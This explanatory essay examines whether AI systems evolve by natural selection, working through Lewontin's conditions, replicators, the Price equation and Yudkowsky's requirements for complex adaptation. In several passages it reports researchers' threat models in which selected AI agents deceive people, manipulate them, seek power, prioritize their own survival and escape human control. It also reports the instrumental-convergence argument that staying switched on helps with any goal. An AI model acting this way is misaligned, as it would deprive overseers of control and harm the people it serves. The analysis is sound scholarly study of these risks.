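# Does AI evolve by natural selection? The dispute over the Darwinian framing and the conditions a claim must meet

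## What do people mean when they say that AI evolves?

The Darwinian framing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that AI systems change through natural selection, as living species do. In natural selection, individuals with some inherited traits leave more offspring than others, so those traits become more common. Charles Darwin set out the theory in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 to explain how plants and animals come to fit their surroundings. Some researchers argue that the same process acts on AI, or soon will, and predict that AI systems will therefore become selfish and humans will lose control of them. Others reply that the comparison with wild animals is misleading because engineers design AI systems and customers choose among them.

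Part of the disagreement comes from the word "evolves." People use it about AI in four main senses, and only one of them implies natural selection.

### Four meanings of one verb

People who say that AI evolves most often mean only that it changes over time, as tax law does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when it calls general-purpose AI "a rapidly evolving and highly consequential technology". It is true that AI changes over time, but we can't infer from this how AI systems will behave.

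In a second use, "AI evolves" means that AI changes for the better. The same report notes that leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. This kind of improvement does not require a population or offspring. For example, a programmer can improve a single program by fixing its bugs.

Computer scientists also use "evolve" in a technical sense, to describe what happens in an evolutionary algorithm. This is a search method modelled on natural selection. It generates many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and alters those to make the next batch. AlphaEvolve, a coding system that Google announced in May 2025, is an example. According to the online essay *The Loop Is Already Closed*, Google's Gemini model writes variants of an algorithm, an automatic test scores them, and the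 system selects the best performers. Google used it to improve the scheduling of work in its data centres. In that case, the search evolves the scheduling program and does not create a population of competing Geminis.

The remaining sense is the literal Darwinian one, in which AI systems form a population and natural selection acts on it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that evolution needs only information that can replicate and some variation that affects how well it replicates, and that modern AI systems "already meet these conditions". The research paper it reports on, *Evolvable AI* (2026) by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, is more guarded and states that AI capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher.

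A speaker can easily shift from the first sense to the fourth within one sentence, as in "Chatbots are evolving quickly, and evolution favours whatever is best at surviving." Most people will accept the first half, because new versions come out every few months. The second half is about natural selection, and the sentence gives no reason to think that the release of new versions is a case of it. But a listener who accepts both halves comes away believing that chatbots are getting better at surviving.

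Hendrycks (2023) uses "evolve" loosely in places in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper at the centre of the debate. Hendrycks opens by asking what will follow as AIs "evolve and eventually surpass us", which could mean no more than progress, and later says that web browsers "evolve on a weekly basis" by patching bugs, though a patch is a change that engineers make to one product. The decline of Internet Explorer and the spread of Chrome, which Hendrycks also describes, is a better candidate for selection because rival variants spread at different rates. Hendrycks also argues that AI meets a formal definition of natural selection, so the paper's case does not rest on the double meaning of "evolve".

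Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, studied evolutionary vocabulary in three fields: evolutionary computing, Artificial Life (the attempt to build lifelike systems in software or hardware) and research on existential risk. Writers in these fields occasionally go beyond borrowing an idea from biology and present AI as a non-human species under the same pressures as organisms. Nugen is concerned about what happens when a general audience encounters this description without the biological scholarship that would qualify it.

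### Natural selection in a moth

The peppered moth is a useful example because the whole process is visible in one trait. Its common British forms include a pale, speckled one and a dark one, and versions of a single gene determine which form a moth takes. Dark moths became common in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the bark where the moths rest by day, and have become rare again since 1970. The standard explanation is that birds eat more of the moths that stand out against the bark.

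By the 1990s many biologists doubted this, partly because earlier experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks. Michael Majerus therefore released 4,864 live moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge, where the bark was clean. After he died, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Four hours after sunrise, 100 of the 342 dark moths had gone (29 per cent), compared with 963 of the 4,522 pale ones (21 per cent). Majerus saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. Allowing for differences between years, a dark moth's chance of surviving each day was about 9 per cent lower than a pale one's. Between 2001 and 2007 the dark form's share of the local wild population fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent.

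Four terms that recur in arguments about AI are easiest to learn here.

*Fitness* is the expected number of descendants or copies that an entity leaves, not a measure of its quality. A dark moth in a clean wood may be as strong and healthy as its pale neighbours, but it is less fit because a bird is more likely to find it before it breeds. If soot blackens the trees, the dark moth becomes fitter than the pale ones.

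*Heritability* is the degree to which offspring resemble their parents in a trait more than they resemble the rest of the population. Suppose the dark moths had been dark only because soot stuck to their wings. Birds would still have eaten them, but the survivors could not have passed on their paleness, so next year's moths would have been no paler.

A *replicator* is anything whose structure affects how many copies of it are made. In this example, the replicator is the gene variant for dark wings. A whole moth is not a replicator, because it mixes the genes of two parents and so is not a copy of either.

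In biology, a *generation* is one round of reproduction. Selection acts over generations, and Hendrycks expects it to act fast on AI because several AI generations could, in principle, pass within minutes. But in the AI industry, "a new generation of models" usually means a product launch, which counts as a generation in the biological sense only if the new model inherits something from an older one.

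### What there is to copy in an AI system

Anyone who says that AI evolves has to decide what counts as an individual AI and what counts as its offspring. Both are clear for moths, but for AI the possible answers come from the way developers build the systems.

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made up of many simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*, and the weights largely determine what the model does with an input. During *training*, the model works through a very large number of examples while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy exactly.

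van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, propose that training itself deserves the name of evolution and that "learning" is the wrong metaphor for it. They borrow a ranking from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the lowest kind of creature, the Darwinian, has abilities that selection fixed before its life began. There is something to the comparison, since a finished language model does arrive with most of its abilities in place. But ordinary training corrects one set of weights, step by step. It does not set many models side by side and let some leave more descendants than others, so it lacks what makes the moth a case of natural selection.

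Reproduction looks more plausible at the next stage, when developers train an existing model further on new data, for instance to adapt a general model to radiological images. The result, called a *fine-tune*, starts from its parent's weights and so tends to resemble its parent. If the parent is an *open-weight model*, anyone can download its weights and fine-tune it without asking, and the original developer cannot recall the copies.

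Traits can also pass between models that share no file. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. An AI model can, in effect, acquire a rival company's style of reasoning, unlike a moth, which cannot copy its neighbour's wing colour.

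Finally, an *agent* is a model together with tools, memory and instructions that let it pursue a goal with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier systems by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Two agents with identical weights may behave differently because their instructions differ. So a claim that "the most successful AIs will spread" could be about a file of weights, a set of instructions or a commercial product, and evidence that one of these spreads is not evidence that the others do.

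### Butler's machines and the ladder of progress

The idea that machines evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, reviewing the *Origin*, compared the variation of species to the changes people make to their boats. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early writing on self-reproducing machines, suggests that this may be the first published comparison of its kind. Boats don't reproduce, and Gray wrote only that their variations would pass to their offspring, like those of cattle, "if boats could engender".

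Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter describes machines as a new kingdom of life that followed the plants and the animals, with a line of descent from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*. Butler writes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that humans will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

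Two remarks in the letter have held up better than its prophecy. Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, meaning that people do the selecting. Butler also conceded that machines would depend on people "for even the continuance of their species" until they had reproductive organs of their own. Much of the present dispute is about whether people still do the selecting for AI and whether AI still depends on them to reproduce.

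Around 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, removed both limits in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself. The copies vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings find fuel most easily and run longest. This is natural selection in the full sense, with no human choosing which machines survive. The paper did not appear in print until 1994, so it had little influence on how people talked about machine evolution.

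Butler's letter, by contrast, helped to spread the mistaken idea that evolution climbs towards higher forms. It presents minerals, plants, animals and machines as successive steps, each arising from the last. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in current conditions, whether or not anyone would call it higher. Dark moths became more common while the bark was black and less common once it was clean, and neither colour was more advanced. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find the same mistake behind many old predictions about machines and some recent ones, which assume that natural selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence and that artificial minds must therefore be the next stage.

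Correcting this mistake does not refute the modern argument, which does not assume that evolution is a ladder. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the *Evolvable AI* paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which is far from intelligent but still manipulates the mammals it infects. On this view, an evolving AI system could do serious harm well before it matched human intelligence.

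### What hangs on the fourth meaning

Predictions that AI will turn selfish rely on natural selection, not just on AI changing quickly. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, and does not imply a conscious motive. In conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that if advanced systems are badly programmed, natural selection will favour those that "prioritize their own survival above all else". Hendrycks predicts that competition among companies and militaries will produce agents that deceive people and gain power, until humanity loses control of its future. Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and manipulation in what they call the ecosystem scenario, where AI systems reproduce in an open environment and human control erodes.

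Some optimists use the same premise to argue the opposite. Boudry and Friederich cite the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argue that humans crave dominance because they evolved, and that since AI has not evolved, there is no reason to expect it to share the craving. This reassurance fails if AI does undergo natural selection. But even if AI does not evolve, the separate argument from instrumental convergence would be unaffected. It holds that staying switched on and gathering resources help with nearly any goal, so capable systems may seek both whatever their origin.

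Boudry and Friederich agree that natural selection, minimally defined, acts on AI, but they argue that it need not make AI selfish as long as people do the choosing. They compare AI to livestock, which became docile because breeders chose docile animals. They also accept that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The remaining disagreement is over which kind of selection AI is under and how soon that might change.

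The answer affects policy. Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems kept under complete, central human control. Boudry objected in *PNAS*, the journal that had published them, that they had overstated how near the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst that experts consider possible. The following week, Rana and Singh argued in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that before regulators can control replication or heredity, they need a reproducible way to tell which AI systems can evolve.

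## What are the minimal conditions for natural selection?

A group can change because each of its members changes, as when every child in a class grows taller over a year, or because some types of member persist and others disappear, even if no individual member changes. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call theories of the first kind of change "transformational" and theories of the second, including Darwin's, "variational".

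When a developer updates every installed copy of a chatbot, the change is transformational, however large, whereas it is variational if copies of one chatbot multiply while another disappears. Natural selection is one kind of variational change, and biologists have often tried to state briefly the conditions a population must meet for it to occur.

### Lewontin's two lists

The most commonly cited list comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three principles:

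1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. These different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

According to Lewontin, a population will evolve for as long as all three conditions hold. Boudry and Friederich note that Hendrycks relies on this formal definition.

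Lewontin later changed the third principle. His essay "Adaptation", reprinted in 1985 in *The Dialectical Biologist*, requires the variation to be at least partly heritable, but not fitness. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this is an improvement. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has, so height can evolve without fitness being heritable.

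The revision also replaced the 1970 list's reference to rates of reproduction with numbers of offspring, which leaves out timing. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves two offspring, so by the 1985 list there is no difference in fitness. But after four days, one A has become sixteen and one B has become four. Anyone applying the conditions to AI should therefore count copies over a period, such as a month, as well as copies per model.

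### Why the lists mention neither genes nor life

Darwin knew nothing about genes, and Lewontin's argument does not require them. For inheritance, his 1970 paper requires only a correlation between parents and offspring, which could come from genes, other material in the cell or culture. It does not require a shortage of food or space either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other. The 1985 list refers to members of a species, but the reasoning does not depend on this.

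Lewontin wanted the principles to cover molecules, cells and populations as well as organisms, and one of his examples is an experiment on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Spiegelman and colleagues put an RNA molecule into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and some of these were copied faster than the original and became more common. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Both it and the original doubled every minute without the chemical, but with the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1.

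The RNA evolved even though it depended entirely on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. So needing people and data centres to reproduce does not, on its own, show that AI systems cannot evolve.

In 1995 Daniel Dennett described natural selection as a *substrate-neutral* algorithm, a term Boudry and Friederich also use. He meant that it runs wherever certain minimal conditions hold, whatever material carries out its steps, just as long division gives the same answer in pencil or on a computer. If Dennett is right, the fact that silicon is not alive doesn't rule out the evolution of AI, but someone still has to show that a particular population of AI systems meets the conditions.

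Godfrey-Smith omits two requirements that people often assume: that variation is random and that no human does the selecting. Selection can also act on variants directed towards improvement, but it may then explain less of the outcome. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to biological theory. The involvement of engineers therefore does not settle whether AI meets the minimal definition, though it may greatly affect which traits spread.

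### What replicators add

Richard Dawkins starts instead from the thing that gets copied, the replicator, which he defines as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives this definition alongside three properties of replicators: longevity (lasting a long time in the form of copies), fecundity (producing many copies) and copy-fidelity (producing accurate copies).

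On Dawkins's account, natural selection occurs wherever there are active germ-line replicators. A replicator is *active* if it influences its own chance of being copied, and *germ-line* if its line of copies can continue indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* gives the example of a chicken, whose DNA is a germ-line replicator in the egg and a dead-end replicator in the wing. By analogy, the copies of a model that answer customers' questions are dead ends if the developer builds the next model from a master file.

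The philosopher David Hull noticed that biologists arguing over the "unit of selection" often had two different things in mind, replicators and interactors. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) quotes his definitions. A *replicator* "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An *interactor* interacts as a whole with its environment, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A peppered moth is an interactor because birds eat the whole moth, which affects how many copies its genes leave.

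Dawkins used a similar pair of terms, replicator and *vehicle*, but gave the vehicle a lesser role, as a machine that preserves the replicators inside it. Hull counted a whole asexual organism, such as a bacterium, as a replicator, while Dawkins counted only its genome, partly because an organism cannot pass on changes to its own body.

Hull's distinction is useful for AI because people often judge one thing and copy another. Users respond to a running assistant, with its instructions, tools and price, while a developer who wants more of it copies a file of weights. Evidence that users prefer one assistant does not show which part of it will be passed on. The replicator account also helps explain why some genes spread without helping their carriers reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* mentions genes with meiotic drive, which get into more than their expected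 share of eggs or sperm.

Natural selection does not require replicators. Godfrey-Smith argues that inheritance requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen pairs do. Tall parents tend to have tall children, for example, even though a child is not a copy of either parent, and that resemblance is enough for selection to change the average height.

Godfrey-Smith counts one thing as a replicate of another if the two are similar and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that explains the similarity. A photocopied page qualifies even though the photocopier does the copying, and so does a copied file of weights. Distillation from a teacher model to a student is harder to classify. It resembles a case that Godfrey-Smith discusses, a young bird learning its song from an adult. The song passes from one bird's brain to another's through sound,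 so a pattern recurs rather than a single physical structure.

### The Price equation

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how much a population will change, which Lewontin's conditions give no way to do. The equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, splits the change in the average value of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it from the shares of different types in a population, though the derivation is shorter if one counts individuals.

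Let *z* be an individual's value for some trait, such as height, and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves. Let *Z* and *W* be the averages of these two numbers across all the parents. Copies may differ from their parent, so let *d* be the average difference between an individual's copies and the individual itself. Writing E for "the average over all parents", the average trait among the copies is

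Z′ = E(w(z + d)) / W

The *w* inside the brackets is there because a parent with three copies contributes three times to the new average. Multiplying both sides by *W*, and then subtracting *WZ* from both, gives

W(Z′ − Z) = [E(wz) − WZ] + E(wd)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Writing ΔZ for the change in the average, we get the Price equation:

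W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wd)

Cov(w, z) is the *selection term*. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. E(wd) is the *transmission term*, which is negative if copies tend to have less of the trait than their parents. Dividing the sum of the two terms by *W* gives the change in the trait's average.

Suppose 20 of 100 AI agents have a trait, such as a habit of flattering users. Those 20 leave an average of 1.5 copies each, and the other 80 leave an average of 1 each. An agent scores 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it does not, so *Z* is the trait's share of the population, 0.20. The 100 agents leave 30 + 80 = 110 copies, so *W* is 1.10.

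If every copy keeps its parent's trait, the transmission term is zero. The selection term is 0.30 − (1.10 × 0.20) = 0.08, and dividing it by 1.10 gives a rise of 0.073. The trait's share rises from 20 per cent to 27.3 per cent, or 30 of 110 copies.

Now suppose that only two thirds of the copies of agents with the trait keep it, perhaps because users retrain the agents after copying them, and that no other agent's copies acquire it. Ten of the 30 copies lose the trait, so the transmission term is −10/100, or −0.10, which outweighs the selection term of 0.08. The trait's share falls to 20 out of 110, or 18.2 per cent, even though agents with the trait leave 50 per cent more copies than the rest.

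At least 22 of the 110 copies must have the trait for its share not to fall. Only 30 copies could have it, so at least 73.3 per cent of those must keep it. In general, the required proportion is the average fitness of the population divided by the fitness of agents with the trait, here 1.10/1.5.

The requirement becomes stricter as the trait spreads, because the average agent becomes fitter. When half the agents have the trait, copies must keep it 83.3 per cent of the time. If they keep it 90 per cent of the time, its share will climb from 20 per cent and level off at 70 per cent. So a trait with a large advantage in copying may not take over, or even become more common.

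The same equation shows that selection does not always make a population fitter. Harris applies it to fitness itself by letting *z* be the number of copies an individual leaves. If offspring inherit fitness perfectly, average fitness can never fall, a result that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. But it can fall if copies can differ from their parents, as in the example with two-thirds copying, where average fitness drops from 1.10 to 1.09.

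### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in that example, even though the trait is declining. The agents vary, those with the trait leave more copies, and the trait is heritable, since two thirds of their copies have it and none of the other agents' copies do. If 73.3 per cent of the copies made by agents with the trait had it, the conditions would still hold, but the trait's share would not change.

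Godfrey-Smith discusses several cases of this kind, including one about wealth from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Four people are rich, four are in the middle and four are poor. Two of the rich have two rich children each, and the other two have one child each, who drops to the middle. The four people in the middle have one child each, and two of these children become poor. Two of the poor have one poor child each, and the other two have none. Richer people tend to have more children, and richer parents tend to have richer children, with a heritability of 0.74. But the next generation again has four people in each class, because children are on average poorer than their parents, which cancels the effect of the rich having more children.

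In another case, the individual that reproduces most does not reliably pass on its height. Three short individuals leave one short offspring each, and two tall ones leave one tall offspring each. A third tall individual leaves seven, of which four are tall and three are short. On average, tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and their offspring are taller, yet half the population is tall in both generations. The same could happen with an AI model that has thousands of fine-tuned versions, if fine-tuning often removed the trait in question.

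Godfrey-Smith also describes a population in which individuals of medium height do best but have some short and some tall offspring, which replace the extremes that selection removes. He accepts that cases in which selection exactly cancels a bias in inheritance may be special. A more ordinary case arises in sexual species. Suppose that animals with two copies of one gene variant are tall, those with two copies of another are short, and those with one of each are of medium height and have the most offspring. Medium parents keep producing some tall and some short young because each parent passes on one of its two variants at random. The population settles into a stable mix of heights, although height is heritable and fitness differs with it.

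Some philosophers would say natural selection is still acting on this population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same equations describe the population before and after it reaches the stable mix, so it would be odd if the theory stopped applying at that point. Darwin used natural selection to explain why some plants keep two forms of flower. If these philosophers are right, a stable mix of AI models would not show that selection was absent.

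Conversely, a trait can spread without being selected. Its bearers may have more offspring by chance, or the trait may accompany another one that increases reproduction. For instance, an AI model's writing style could spread because the model is cheap. The Price equation would give a positive selection term for the style, since it measures whether style and copying are correlated, not why.

Godfrey-Smith therefore proposes a stricter list, for populations whose generations do not overlap:

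- The trait varies.
- It covaries with the number of offspring, partly because the trait itself makes a difference to that number.
- It is heritable, and inheritance has no bias in either direction.

He also measures heritability in a way that gives more weight to parents with more offspring, which deals with the tall parent of seven.

### Survival without descendants

A population can also change without reproduction. In Godfrey-Smith's simplest case, individuals of type B die of disease more often than those of type A, so the share of type A rises. He calls this *culling*. Some writers use "natural selection" for this sorting alone, and others use it for the whole cycle of sorting, reproduction and inheritance. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it, though he allows that the boundary is partly a matter of choice. The *Natural Selection*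 entry describes a 2021 proposal by Papale to drop reproduction from the conditions.

The Price equation does not distinguish culling from selection with reproduction. If we count each survivor as one copy of itself and each death as zero copies, culling produces a selection term and perfect transmission. But culling can only remove types that were there at the start, and it stops changing the mix once only one type is left. When survivors reproduce and pass on their traits, new variants can arise among their descendants, and selection can act on those too.

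The moths that vanished within a few hours in Majerus's garden were evidence of culling. Showing that the moths evolved also required knowing that they inherit their wing colour and that the dark form's share of the wild population fell.

The same distinction applies to AI products. Suppose a company sells five chatbots and withdraws the three that customers like least. The average chatbot on sale is now more popular, but this is only culling. It becomes evolution by natural selection if the company builds new models from the remaining two, and the new models inherit whatever made those two popular.

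### What the conditions leave open

Knowing that a population meets Lewontin's conditions is not enough to predict how fast it will change. With perfect copying, the trait in the worked example would spread to more than half the population within four generations. If its advantage were 1 per cent instead of 50 per cent, this would take 140 generations, though the conditions hold in both cases. The time also depends on whether a generation lasts a minute or a year.

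The conditions also do not determine the direction of evolution. The resistant RNA had an advantage only when a particular chemical was in the mixture. To predict which AI traits will spread, one has to know what leads people, or other AI systems, to make more copies.

A population can also meet the conditions without evolving anything complex. Two variants of a single trait are enough to meet them, and selection ends once one variant has replaced the other. An eye requires cumulative selection, in which each of many rounds builds on what earlier rounds kept. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a longer and stricter list of conditions for cumulative selection. Boudry and Friederich add that populations can meet even the minimal conditions to different degrees, and Godfrey-Smith's later idea of Darwinian spaces helps describe these differences.

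Finally, none of the conditions concerns motives. Dawkins called genes selfish because the alternative versions of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome, so one can become more common only if the others become rarer. Boudry and Friederich point out that this is also true of genes in domesticated animals, but does not make the animals selfish. A gene variant that makes cattle docile is selfish in Dawkins's sense if breeders' preference for docile cattle helps it replace its rivals.

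## When is selection strong enough to build complex traits?

Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. He argued that natural selection will continue indefinitely because "you have selection pressure" as long as resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007) quotes this forecast in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* and asks how much selection pressure there would be.

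Metzger has a point under Lewontin's conditions, because heritable differences in fitness are enough for some selection. But that selection may be too weak or too brief to build anything. Yudkowsky is concerned with complex adaptations, which are traits, such as an eye, that have many parts and work only when those parts are together.

### Seven requirements

Yudkowsky lists seven requirements for selection to produce complex adaptations. Each one excludes a different kind of failure.

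1. *The entities replicate.* Something that merely lasts a long time can outlive its rivals, but later ones will not resemble it.
2. *Their characteristics vary substantially.* If all the copies are nearly identical, selection has almost nothing to act on.
3. *Their reproduction varies substantially.* Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves the whole species from extinction. Everyone benefits equally, so carriers leave no more offspring than anyone else and the gene does not become more common.
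4. *Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated.* A trait that helps only on rare occasions is very unlikely to spread. Yudkowsky argues that if psychic powers existed, we would see everyone using them all the time, because a complex ability cannot evolve without constant use.
5. *Offspring inherit characteristics accurately over many generations.* If the resemblance between ancestors and descendants fades after four generations, any selection before that leaves no trace.
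6. *Newborns often make up a significant part of the breeding population.* If nobody dies, a full population has no room for fitter offspring.
7. *All of this continues for many rounds.* A single round can remove the worst of the existing types, but later rounds have to add the improvements.

The first five are mostly stricter versions of Lewontin's conditions, with words such as "substantial" and "high-fidelity" added. The last two concern time. The second and seventh together also imply a steady supply of new variants, because selection would otherwise use up the initial differences.

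### How slowly a good mutation spreads

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky worked out how slow natural selection is in living things. Suppose carriers of a mutation leave 3 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, which biologists would consider a large advantage. The mutation still has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, an outcome called *fixation*.

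The chance is low because a new mutation starts in one individual, which may die young or happen to leave no offspring. Let *s* be the advantage, here 0.03, and let *p* be the chance that one carrier's line of descendants never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring do. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + *s* (following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution), then

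1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When *s* and *p* are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − p − sp + p²/2. Cancelling the matching terms leaves sp = p²/2, so p = 2s. Population size does not appear because the risk of losing the variant comes in the first few generations, when it has few carriers.

The result holds only for small advantages in large populations. A reader of LessWrong's 2011 rerun of the post gives a fuller formula, in which *N* is the size of the population:

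Chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

For a 3 per cent advantage in a large population, this gives a 5.8 per cent chance of fixation, close to the 6 per cent from the simple formula, 2s. For a 50 per cent advantage it gives 63 per cent, whereas 2s gives 100 per cent. Another reader pointed out that the simple formula also assumes a constant population size, and that a mutation has a better chance if the population is growing.

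A mutation that does spread takes a long time:

Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

When a beneficial mutation spreads through a population of *N*, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at about 1 to *N* and has to reach about *N* to 1, so it must grow by a factor of about N². If the mutation's advantage is *s*, each generation multiplies the ratio by 1 + *s*, and the spread takes roughly ln(N²)/s generations, or 2 ln(N)/s. A 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and 875 in a population of 500,000, so population size matters little. The size of the advantage matters much more. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs 2,763 generations. The ratio reaches one to one halfway through, so the mutation in the first example takes about 384 generations to reach half the population.

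If the mutation dies out, the population must wait for it to occur again. With one copying error per hundred million DNA bases per generation, Yudkowsky estimates a wait of about a hundred generations in a population of a million. Each occurrence has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, so the mutation would have to occur about 17 times on average, which would take about 1,700 generations. That is longer than the 921 generations it would then take to spread.

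Complex traits take longer still because their parts depend on each other. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals that also have gene A. When 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to 10 per cent. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on both is unlikely to spread until B is common too. Yudkowsky accepted in the comments that these steps can overlap, since B is under considerable selection pressure once half the population has A.

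These figures are in generations, not years. If programs copied themselves once a minute, 768 generations would take less than 13 hours. If each generation were a new commercial model released every six months, the same number would take 384 years.

### Corporations, stars and nanodevices

Yudkowsky argues that corporations fail the fifth requirement, accurate inheritance, even though they compete for limited resources, sometimes set up new companies and sometimes go out of business. Much of a corporation's character comes from its senior managers, and a spin-off cannot have a copy of its parent's chief executive.

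Even a small loss of resemblance can stop a trait from spreading. By the Price equation rule used for the AI agents above, a rare trait with a 3 per cent advantage becomes rarer unless at least 97.1 per cent of copies keep it (1 divided by 1.03). If a management habit led to 3 per cent more spin-offs, about 97 in every 100 spin-offs would have to keep the habit for it to spread this way. Corporations have also had little time to evolve. Yudkowsky estimates that they would be at most ten generations in, even if they had copied themselves perfectly.

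Several readers replied that corporations pass on a great deal, including employees, documents, software and business methods, and that rivals can copy a good idea without any corporation reproducing. One cited Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan as the unit of selection. The business plan is a better candidate than the corporation, but corporations don't necessarily evolve just because business plans do. Another reader doubted that people copy plans accurately, because two people rarely understand an idea in the same way.

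Exact copies of an AI model's weights easily pass this test. It is less clear whether a new model trained from scratch does, because it may resemble the old one only as loosely as a spin-off resembles its parent company.

Stars do not meet the first requirement. They are culled, as corporations are by bankruptcy, and the ones we see tend to be long-lived because we are less likely to see a star that exploded soon after it formed. But a star that burns for longer does not make other stars burn for longer, so Yudkowsky expects that astronomers will never find stars with intricate internal structures that seem designed to keep them burning. One reader objected that newer stars contain heavy elements from older ones. But most of these elements come from large stars that explode young, so this kind of inheritance does not favour long life.

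Nanodevices, in this debate, are hypothetical molecular-scale machines that build copies of themselves. They would pass on traits much more reliably than corporations, since they could copy digital instructions accurately for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky argues that designers could still prevent them from evolving by removing the variation. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggested encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A copying error would then produce a useless device instead of a slightly different one. A device with an assembly fault would still pass on the original instructions, so its offspring would not inherit the fault.

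Yudkowsky allows for one exception, which he compares to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A robot arm with a missing atom might build further arms with the same atom missing. If this fault happened to cut the time to make a copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the advantage would be about one part in a hundred million. By the formula for fixation, the fault would need billions of generations to spread through the whole population.

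The devices would also run out of material. If their number doubled each generation, starting from one, then after 266 generations there would be more devices than atoms in the visible universe, which is usually estimated to contain 10^80. That is about a third of the 768 generations in the earlier example. Once the material was gone, evolution could continue only if many devices kept dying and making room for new ones. Yudkowsky fears that such machines could be catastrophic without evolving, because they could consume the Earth and then stay almost unchanged until the Sun died.

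The encryption argument shows that designers could prevent evolution, but only if they chose to. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical book on machines that copy themselves, also recommends strict copying and little variation. But it warns that hardware able to evolve would probably gain abilities faster than centrally planned machinery, so people would be tempted to let it evolve. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly argued that a device with encrypted instructions must do extra work to decrypt them and cannot adapt when its surroundings change. AI developers already introduce variation on purpose whenever they fine-tune a model.

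### Why the designer does most of the work

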